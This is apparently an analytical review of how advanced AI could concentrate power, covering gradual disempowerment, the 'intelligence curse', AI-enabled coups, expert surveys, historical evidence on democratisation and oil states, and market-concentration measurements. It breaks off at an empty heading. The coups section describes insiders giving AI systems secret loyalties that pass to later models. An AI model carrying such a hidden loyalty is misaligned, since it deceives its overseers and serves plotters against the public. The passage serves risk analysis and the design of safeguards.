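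Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The relative case requires much weaker assumptions. Anyone arguing for the absolute case must also explain why governments would let people go hungry in a very rich economy.

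The argument assumes that AI will replace human work across nearly every field, instead of making people more productive, as most earlier machines did. Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with mechanisms and analogies, but they have little direct evidence of the process. They acknowledge that labour's share of American output had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They also suggest tracking other signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws.

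Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online reply that this outcome seems implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system follow its designers' intentions. Capable, loyal AI advisers would presumably warn people of the danger in time and help them avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still gradually lose control even if every system did its own job faithfully. A factory owner's loyal adviser might correctly tell him that he will go bankrupt unless he automates, and his competitors' advisers would tell them the same.

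The main question is whether loyal advisers would also help people make and keep agreements. If the factory owners could all agree to automate more slowly, and check that the others were doing so, good advice might be enough. Without such an agreement, each owner would gain little by slowing down alone, like a laboratory in the race models.

AI could also help citizens understand and contest what institutions do. A resident could ask an AI model to read a 900-page budget and find the cuts that affect her street. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster decisions. But if a ministry and all its critics use models from the same two companies, the critics may miss the same errors as the ministry, and they can't easily check the companies. Chin and colleagues are more hopeful. They think people may keep control of what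 they care about without directly controlling AI.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes its title from the resource curse, the tendency of rentier states to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies with AI that can do most work would have similar reasons to neglect people.

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on labour. If half the workforce, paying half of those taxes, goes on strike, the state loses 40 units, which few governments could ignore. Now suppose that AI companies provide most of the revenue and only 10 units come from labour. The same strike removes 5 units, and the government can wait for the strikers to run out of savings.

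The change also weakens the government's financial reason to help its citizens. A training programme might cost 5 units and raise revenue from labour by 10 per cent. If labour brings in 80 units, the programme adds 8 and leaves the government 3 units better off. If labour brings in only 10, the programme adds 1 and the government loses 4. A government that cared about its citizens might still pay for the programme, but it would no longer profit from doing so.

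Bargaining power would pass to whoever provides the rest of the revenue. If three AI companies pay 25 units each, any one of them could move abroad and cost the state five times as much as the strike. This seems to support those who worry most about private power. But a government that can seize data centres, or stop the companies from leaving, may dominate them and keep the revenue for itself. Workers lose leverage in this calculation, but it doesn't establish whether companies or officials gain it.

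One objection is that voting rights don't depend on work. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. A citizen with no job could vote for a party that promised to tax AI companies. So the loss of revenue from labour would not by itself end democracy. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

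Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting alone doesn't make a government obey the result. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that states became more responsive partly because they needed their people's taxes and military service. Pensioners vote in states that still rely on human workers, soldiers and officials, so their influence doesn't show how elections would work in a state that didn't. The objection's strength therefore depends on whether courts, parties and habits can protect voting rights after the original reasons for granting them have weakened.

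Another reply is to give everyone a share of the capital. If citizens owned the AI companies, they would receive income when their wages disappeared and could vote as shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's counterargument that owning capital may not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

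For example, suppose landowners as a group and everyone else combined each start with an income of 50 units. Income from land grows by 1 per cent a year and all other income by 8 per cent. After 30 years, the landowners are about a third richer, but their share of total income has fallen from 50 to about 12 per cent. This is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

Citizens could avoid the landowners' mistake by owning part of every company, including new ones, through a public fund. This would address Millidge's example better than giving each person shares in today's leading companies. The fund would still need access to young companies before they become valuable, and many of them sell shares only to selected investors. Citizens would also need the state to respect their property. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, economists whom Kulveit and colleagues discuss, raise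 the possibility of people becoming too weak to defend their property rights.

Drago and Laine's remedies rely less on ownership. They want technical defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to put AI under central control. They also want stronger democratic institutions and AI tools that make ordinary people more productive. Their plan depends on workers who use AI staying useful long enough to bargain, which is less likely if AI soon works better without them.

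### Seizing power with AI

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is instead about people who deliberately seize power, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. In the past, such a person needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI that could do their work would make that cooperation less necessary.

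Davidson and his co-authors describe three sources of danger. A leader might replace staff with AI systems loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone inside a developer might give AI systems a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to later models they helped build. And a small group might keep the strongest models for itself and use them to plan, persuade or develop weapons faster than anyone else.

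Both an AI-enabled coup and gradual disempowerment become possible when people lose the check on power that came from being needed. A coup could take place in days, before most people had lost their jobs or skills, while gradual disempowerment might take decades and happen even under well-meaning leaders. The two also need different remedies, since inspections of military AI required by parliament could help prevent a coup but would do little for a translator whose work had disappeared.

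The hardest part for the plotters would be turning better AI into control of a country. Software alone cannot occupy government buildings, and soldiers may fight back. The plotters would probably need AI that already controlled many weapons and essential services, or a very large lead in AI over everyone else. Rivals with similarly capable models could help the government detect and resist the plot.

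Competition therefore has opposite effects in these arguments. Several developers of similar strength offer protection against a coup because none can easily dominate the rest. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes companies and states replace people. In the race models, a close contest can also give developers reason to neglect safety. Relying on competition to restrain power is thus a good answer to fears of a coup, but not to gradual disempowerment.

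Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several groups. A refusal rule is useful only if the plotters can't remove it, so someone outside their control must be able to check the model and the people who train it. Nationalising the developer could stop a chief executive from misusing the AI, but it could also give a president the same opportunity.

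### Expert opinion on power centralisation

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. One of the risks was power centralisation, which 80 participants counted among their areas of expertise.

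For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Under business as usual, the experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. They put the chance at 11 per cent if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

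When all participants, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent. The experts also agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They held governments and developers of general-purpose AI chiefly responsible for preventing most risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that these two groups could fail together, because companies facing competition may be tempted to press governments for weaker rules.

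These figures measure opinion, and the experts may not have been judging the same thing, because the definition combined concentrated power with unequal benefits and rising inequality. One participant worried about governments buying data from AI companies for surveillance. Another pointed to the growing share of the American stock market held by ten companies, and a third expected large companies to drive start-ups out of business. A person could think all of these likely without expecting a coup or the end of democracy. The experts may also have imagined different policies when they made the 11 per cent estimate, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the second scenario brief.

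The selection of participants may have raised the numbers too. Of 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey, and those who were already worried may have been more willing to answer. The experts specialised in AI risk and did not need a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, doesn't account for these possible biases because it reflects only variation among the people who answered.

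The survey is also not independent of the arguments above. One participant gave gradual disempowerment as a reason for putting the chance of catastrophe from a related risk at 10 per cent, and Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues when discussing why power centralisation might persist despite precautions. If the argument is mistaken, experts who found it persuasive may have repeated the mistake in their estimates.

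## Historical and statistical evidence on whether wealth becomes political power

History offers some evidence on whether the feared causes of a future loss of power have led to one before, which expert opinion about the future can't show. The evidence covers whether rulers share power because they need or fear the people, whether states that rely on resource income are less accountable to citizens, and whether money influences policy. All of it comes from societies that depended on human labour, so it applies only indirectly to an economy that might not.

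### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. They argue that elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises, because they would have little reason to keep them once the threat passed. Elites extended the vote instead because it was harder to take back.

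Suppose a poor household earns 10 units a year, and a revolution would permanently raise its income to 13, net of what the fighting destroys. The rich can transfer at most 6 units a year to it through taxes, because people hide their income if taxes go any higher. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, and the rich pay only in those years, the household's income averages about 10.6, so it would do better to revolt while it can. The rich can prevent this by extending the vote, which would bring the household 16 every year. But if the poor can threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, the payments bring the average to 14.8, so the household accepts them and the rich keep power.

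The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919. They later corrected the proposition containing this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses the correction.

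Acemoglu and Robinson take their historical evidence from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. In Britain, riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and a recession and the Hyde Park riots of 1866 preceded the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. They reject the idea that the Conservatives passed the 1867 Act to win votes. The Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the party was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election.

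They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. A politician might in any case talk of revolution to frighten opponents into supporting a reform he wanted for other reasons.

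The model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the poor have it, which fits France poorly. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Judging whether voting rights will survive the conditions that produced them requires evidence about how people keep the vote, rather than how they first got it.

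### Statistical tests of the threat of revolution

A correlation between riots and reform is weak evidence that riots cause reform, since the same hardship or political quarrel could cause both. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tried to avoid this problem by counting revolutions in other countries. News of an uprising in Paris might alarm ministers in Copenhagen, but Danish politics did not cause the uprising. Using data on 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938, they estimated that one extra revolutionary event abroad increased the share of potential voters with the right to vote by just under 2 percentage points in the short run and about 33 points in the long run.

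In this kind of equation, the larger figure describes the effect of a threat that stays one event higher year after year, whereas the effect of a single uprising would fade. News from abroad could have encouraged reformers as well as frightening ministers. The working paper called the threat a causal determinant of reform, but the published version of *Workers of the world, unite!* claims only evidence "consistent with" the hypothesis.

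Droughts offer another way to separate cause from coincidence, because governments don't cause them. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column on African countries by Toke Aidt and his co-authors on Naked Capitalism, reports that drought, through its effect on riots, raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that drought affects reform only through riots, but a drought might also weaken a dictator by emptying the treasury.

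The most detailed tests concern Britain's 1832 reform. Farm labourers rose up across the English countryside in the Swing riots, between the elections of 1830 and 1831. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared those counts with the share of seats won in 1831 by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, allowing for earlier election results.

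Each additional riot nearby went with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the pro-reform share, which rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but they calculate an increase to 48.1 per cent, which is a little under two-fifths of it. Their other methods gave estimates two to five times as large. One of these used the walking time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, to predict how many riots a constituency would have. They also checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

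This is good evidence that fear changed votes, but weaker evidence that reform worked as a binding promise to the poor. The rioting labourers did not get the vote in 1832, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters has no value as a commitment. They say the model could be extended to cover gradual reform.

The same two economists, Aidt and Franck, got a different result when they studied politicians. The House of Commons passed the bill's second reading in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301, so almost any influence on members could have changed the result. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* compares each member's vote with the violence, petitions and public meetings in his area, and with what he stood to gain or lose from the new electoral map. Violence in towns had some influence, but rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful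 agitation mattered more than fear of revolution, and self-interest mattered too. One possible reason for the difference is that the voters lived near the riots, while most members did not live in their constituencies.

Evidence from Russia is also mixed. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) found that under the reforms of the 1860s, peasants received less representation in districts with more frequent unrest. This fits the idea that rulers can placate a frequent threat without sharing power. But the redistribution that followed did not fit the model's central claim that representation commits rulers to future transfers.

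### Reform without fear

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer a rival explanation, that many members of an elite gain by admitting more voters. When few people can vote, politicians win by giving favours to the voters they need. When many can vote, such favours become too expensive, and politicians must offer something that benefits everybody.

Suppose a hypothetical town has 100 voters and a budget of £1,020. One candidate promises £20 to each of 51 voters. His rival promises to spend the money on a drain worth £15 to every resident. The first candidate wins, because 51 voters prefer £20 to £15. But a voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect only £10.20, so he would prefer a system that produced the drain. If the town has 10,000 voters, the same budget gives a bare majority only about 20p each, and the drain wins easily.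 The original 100 voters therefore have a reason to extend the vote, even if the people without it pose no threat.

British towns badly needed drains. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, and a cholera epidemic killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Lizzeri and Persico note that local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and that much of this spending went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Meanwhile, welfare spending fell from a peak of 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, so if the vote was a promise to redistribute money to the poor, that redistribution was slow to come.

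Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. The two accounts depend partly on the end date chosen, and 1927 comes after a world war that raised taxes for other reasons. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear may have played a part, but argue that reform could have happened without it.

In both explanations, ordinary people have some hold over the rich because they could do damage or pass on diseases. Neither shows that elites share power with people they can safely ignore. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people have influence partly because institutions need them. However, the evidence from petitions suggests that organised opinion can also matter by itself, at least in a parliament where a few votes decide the outcome.

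### Oil and democracy

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" depends on an analogy with states funded by oil. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. A ruler with oil money needs less from taxpayers and can pay supporters and fund the police.

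Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, which makes it hard to isolate oil's effect on democracy. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it would probably also have been less democratic even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2009) therefore assembled long historical records and compared each country with its own past. If oil damages democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to democratise, as it relies more on oil. They found no such association.

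Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, which begin in 1800, to test whether oil's effect had changed over time. In the published version (2014), they accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They argue that the events of the 1970s allowed governments in developing countries to capture oil profits. A country could therefore have had a lot of oil in 1950 without its ruler getting much money from it.

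Missing data complicate the dispute, because researchers who drop incomplete records may be left with an unrepresentative set of countries. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled the gaps with multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible estimates and carries the uncertainty into the results. His results support Andersen and Ross. However, oil may have had little visible effect before the 1980s and 1990s, when many autocracies without oil became democracies, partly because there were fewer transitions that it could have prevented.

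van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as countries that have done well despite, or because of, their resources. Both held competitive elections before the money arrived. Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when it already had an old parliament, independent courts and an established system of taxation. It later put most of the state's oil income into a public investment fund and limited how much governments could spend each year. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public services, so Norwegian politicians continue to need productive citizens. Venezuela is a warning against making too much of the order of events, since it held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down.

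Oil is a fair comparison for AI income in one important respect, because both could bring in a great deal of money while employing few people. The change Andersen and Ross describe suggests that ownership matters too. If the state took over AI companies or drew most of its revenue from them, it might gain the independence from taxpayers that oil states gained in the 1970s. If the profits stayed with private owners, the oil studies would be little help in judging what those owners could do with the money.

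In other respects the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Oil from the best fields sells for much more than it costs to produce, whereas close competition between AI developers could push prices so low that little profit is left to tax. A company may also be able to put its next data centre in another country, whereas an oil field can't move. Finally, the clearest finding is that oil helps existing autocrats survive, not that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

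But the comparison may also understate the danger, because even an oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, and no ruler in any historical dataset could replace them with AI.

### Whether the wealthy get their way

In established democracies, the usual concern is that the rich influence policy without changing who can vote. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each, they recorded what people at different incomes wanted, based on surveys, what positions major interest groups took, and whether the change took place within four years.

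The US government adopted a policy change about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent Americans supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did. After Gilens and Page allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no separate effect. Average citizens still often got what they wanted, but apparently because richer people wanted it too.

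Critics answer that the two groups agreed too often for this method to separate their influence reliably. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class took opposite sides on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of these and the middle class on 47 per cent. Omar Bashir noted that the original model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

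Counting wins treats a minor rule and a major tax cut as equally important. It also favours whichever side wants things to stay as they are, since most proposals fail. Gilens and Page defined the affluent as people at the ninetieth percentile of income, about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. These were successful dentists and managers, not the owners of AI companies, so the study is weaker evidence about very concentrated wealth than people often assume.

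Research on mergers tests the link between market power and political power more directly. *Political Power and Market Power*, by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, combines American data on mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. It finds large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, and weaker evidence that contributions increased. Companies may merge and lobby for the same reason, such as an expected change in regulation, so the paper also uses a method that predicts a company's mergers from wider merger trends.

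A calculation shows why a merger might have this effect. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $10 million to an industry of five equal firms, and the lobbying needed to get it costs $3 million. Each firm would gain $2 million, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If two merge, the new firm gains $4 million and has a reason to pay. However, the finding covers only how much firms spend on lobbying, so it does not show how often they get the rule.

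### AI money in American politics

AI companies have begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light, uniform national regulation. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Public First, a rival network founded by two former congressmen, supports stronger safeguards, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026. Meta has funded its own committees, which focus on state politics.

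A political committee may announce pledges, but it reports a donation to the Federal Election Commission only when the money arrives, so announced totals can differ from those in official filings. Separate lobbying disclosures to Congress show that Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total includes lobbying on many subjects besides AI.

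Leading the Future's $125 million is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $16 billion that candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections. But a committee can concentrate its money on a few primaries, where turnout is low and a few million dollars can buy a large share of the advertising. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on the safety of frontier models and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. The attacks gave him publicity and a reason to ask opponents of the industry for donations. Because several well-known candidates were running, the result alone could not show what effect the advertising had.

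The midterm elections of November 2026 will raise the same problem on a larger scale. Donors often back candidates who were going to win anyway, so a committee can report many victories without having caused any. Researchers would learn more from comparing similar races with and without the spending, or from checking whether legislators changed their positions after a committee entered a race, than from counting victories. They might still miss a legislator who quietly drops a bill because she saw what happened to another politician.

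The two sides disagree about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many AI companies and investors prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, while opponents fear that Congress will remove state protections without adequately replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a state from passing one.

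This episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about wealth and power. The industry's wealth did not prevent the moratorium's almost unanimous defeat. Yet the moratorium's supporters tried again through the president a few months later, and few ordinary citizens could have kept up a campaign in both Congress and the White House. The administration also had its own reasons to want pre-emption, including competition with China, so the order does not prove that the companies' money secured it.

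### The East India Company

Some companies have gone beyond influencing governments and become governments themselves. England's East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter granting it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The state therefore helped make the Company rich, and the Company spent some of its wealth on bribes to keep its charter, which a parliamentary inquiry uncovered in 1695.

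The Company also had soldiers, at first to guard its trading posts. In 1757, its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with the help of local bankers and a general who changed sides. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It could then use those taxes to pay for a larger army and conquer more territory. The Indians who paid the taxes had no vote in the Company, whose shareholders chose its directors in London.

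Parliament gained control only slowly, and its first real opportunity came when the Company ran short of money. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a credit crisis in Europe, the directors had to ask the government for a loan. It lent them £1.4 million in 1773, and Parliament passed an Act regulating the Company's rule in India. In 1783, the Company was still strong enough to help defeat a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and the ministry that proposed the bill fell. A milder Act in 1784 created a government board to supervise the Company.

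The charter also had to be renewed every twenty years, which gave rival merchants a regular chance to object. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. The Company continued to govern much of India until a great rebellion began in 1857. The British government took over its territories and army in 1858, more than ninety years after the Company had started collecting taxes in Bengal. Indians remained under foreign rule and still had no vote.

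## Measurements of who owns compute, capital and customers

Committees of the House of Commons examined the East India Company's books when it asked for a loan in 1772, but no public body has examined those of the whole AI industry. Analysts instead estimate who owns compute, capital and customers from company accounts, surveys and chip deliveries. Their estimates show very few chip suppliers, a handful of large cloud companies, and developers that overtake one another every few months.

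### Chips and the factories that make them

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, which Nvidia, Google and others design. TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 per cent in mid-2025. That share alone contributes 4,900 points to the HHI, above the American threshold of 1,800. The revenue includes older chips that many firms can make, so TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher.

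Chip design is also very concentrated. The OECD cites a 90 per cent share for Nvidia in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train and run models. That share would give an index of at least 8,100, but it dates from 2023 and excludes other kinds of AI chip, such as the TPUs that Google designs. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide about three-quarters of that. Google's TPUs are therefore about 19 per cent of the total, which leaves at most 81 per cent for Nvidia and reduces its contribution to the index to 6,600 or less.

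TPUs and GPUs belong in the same market if customers can choose between them. Google used to keep its TPUs for its own use or rent them out through its cloud. It now also sells them to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to Google's cloud revenue growth.

Four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. A customer that buys a tenth of Nvidia's output and also designs chips can bargain over price, while a new laboratory that wants a few thousand chips lacks that leverage.

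### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its researchers start with chip sales, assign the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and convert each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the count leaves out chips smuggled into China and credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the laboratory using them.

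If Google owns 25 per cent of compute and the other four companies split their 46 per cent equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points to an index of ownership concentration. The most unequal split that keeps Google in the lead would raise this to about 1,700 points. Ownership of compute is therefore less concentrated than chipmaking, even though five companies hold most of it.

Counting compute by user rather than by owner gives a different distribution, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

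If these five laboratories were the whole market, the index would be about 2,220. But an index for five firms cannot be lower than 2,000, so counting only five makes the market "highly concentrated" however compute is divided among them. If the five instead used 70 per cent of all developers' compute and many small developers used the rest, the index would be about 1,090.

Frontier laboratories probably use less than half of all AI compute, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Google and Meta, for example, also need a great deal to choose advertisements and posts for their users. But the laboratories' share may grow quickly. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold in two years.

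### Cloud services

The market research firm Synergy Research Group valued the cloud infrastructure market at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Synergy put Amazon's share at 26 per cent, Microsoft's at 19 and Google's at 16, according to TelecomTV. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) also lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each, SpaceX at 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. With another dozen companies at about 1 per cent each, these shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 1,350, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

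If a customer will consider only the three largest clouds, their shares of that market are 43, 31 and 26 per cent, and the index is about 3,470. A hospital group that needs data centres in many countries might be in this position, while a start-up that wants chips for a month could rent them from dozens of suppliers.

Analysts' estimates of market share also differ for the same companies in the same quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports that Omdia, another research firm, put Amazon at 32 per cent, Microsoft at 22 and Google at 11. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* gives Synergy's figures as 29, 20 and 13. The three companies contribute 1,629 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on Omdia's figures and 1,410 on Synergy's. The difference of 219 points is more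 than twice the increase that American authorities use to screen mergers.

Only about a third of cloud spending goes on AI services. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) reports that neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, had 5 per cent of the whole cloud market early in 2026 but a much larger share of AI services. Shares of the whole cloud market may therefore overstate the position of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in AI.

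### Consumers and businesses

Consumer shares are hard to calculate because many people use several chatbots. OpenAI has around one billion users, and Google's Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, according to TechTarget's *GenAI drives $119B cloud revenue in Q4*. Adding the two figures would double-count anyone who uses both products. The figures also don't distinguish a person who asks one question a month from one who works with a chatbot all day.

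The best-known estimate for business customers comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. In December 2025, it estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770. Menlo benefits if customers and investors believe that Anthropic leads, so its estimate may still be right but needs confirmation from someone without a stake.

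Measuring use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, gives a different result from measuring spending. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens businesses used, up from 23 per cent a year earlier.

Three developers can receive a high share of spending even when businesses use open-weight models heavily, because open-weight models are cheaper. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens, 35 million from an open-weight model at $1 per million and 65 million from a closed model at $5 per million. It spends $35 on the open-weight model and $325 on the closed one, so the open-weight model supplies 35 per cent of the tokens but receives about 10 per cent of the money. Spending is a better measure of who can afford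 to train the next model, while token use is a better measure of which models businesses rely on.

Even revenue isn't always comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models through cloud companies, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says they have recorded these sales differently. If a customer spent $100 on a model this way, Anthropic counted all $100 as revenue and recorded the cloud company's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only $20 of the same sale. Comparing their reported revenues for those years therefore overstates Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI's.

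The table sets out how the index varies between layers and with the definition of the market.

| Market | Date | HHI | Shares from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2023 | at least 8,100 | OECD |
| Contract chipmaking | mid-2025 | at least 4,900 | TrendForce |
| Cloud, three largest companies only | Q3 2026 | 3,470 | TelecomTV |
| Business spending on language models | late 2025 | at least 2,770 | Menlo Ventures |
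| Compute used by five laboratories | December 2025 | 2,220 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud, all companies | Q3 2026 | 1,350 | TelecomTV, ChannelNews |

### Capital spending and venture funding

The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By November, Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026), an investment newsletter, put planned spending by just four of them, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, at more than $760 billion. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

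Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* compares this spending with the American railway boom. It cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that data-centre spending in the United States will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of national output a year. Railway building took 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. The railway figure is money investors spent, whereas most of the data-centre figure is a forecast that could prove too high if demand falls.

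Cloud companies can pay for much of this out of profits from advertising, software and retailing. Independent laboratories must raise money from outside, and a few of them receive most of what is available. Crunchbase, which tracks investment in private companies, counted about $300 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly two-thirds went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, which makes driverless cars. Calling all of this money "venture funding" is misleading, because Amazon and Nvidia, which are not venture capital firms, were among the largest investors in OpenAI.

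### Investors that are also suppliers

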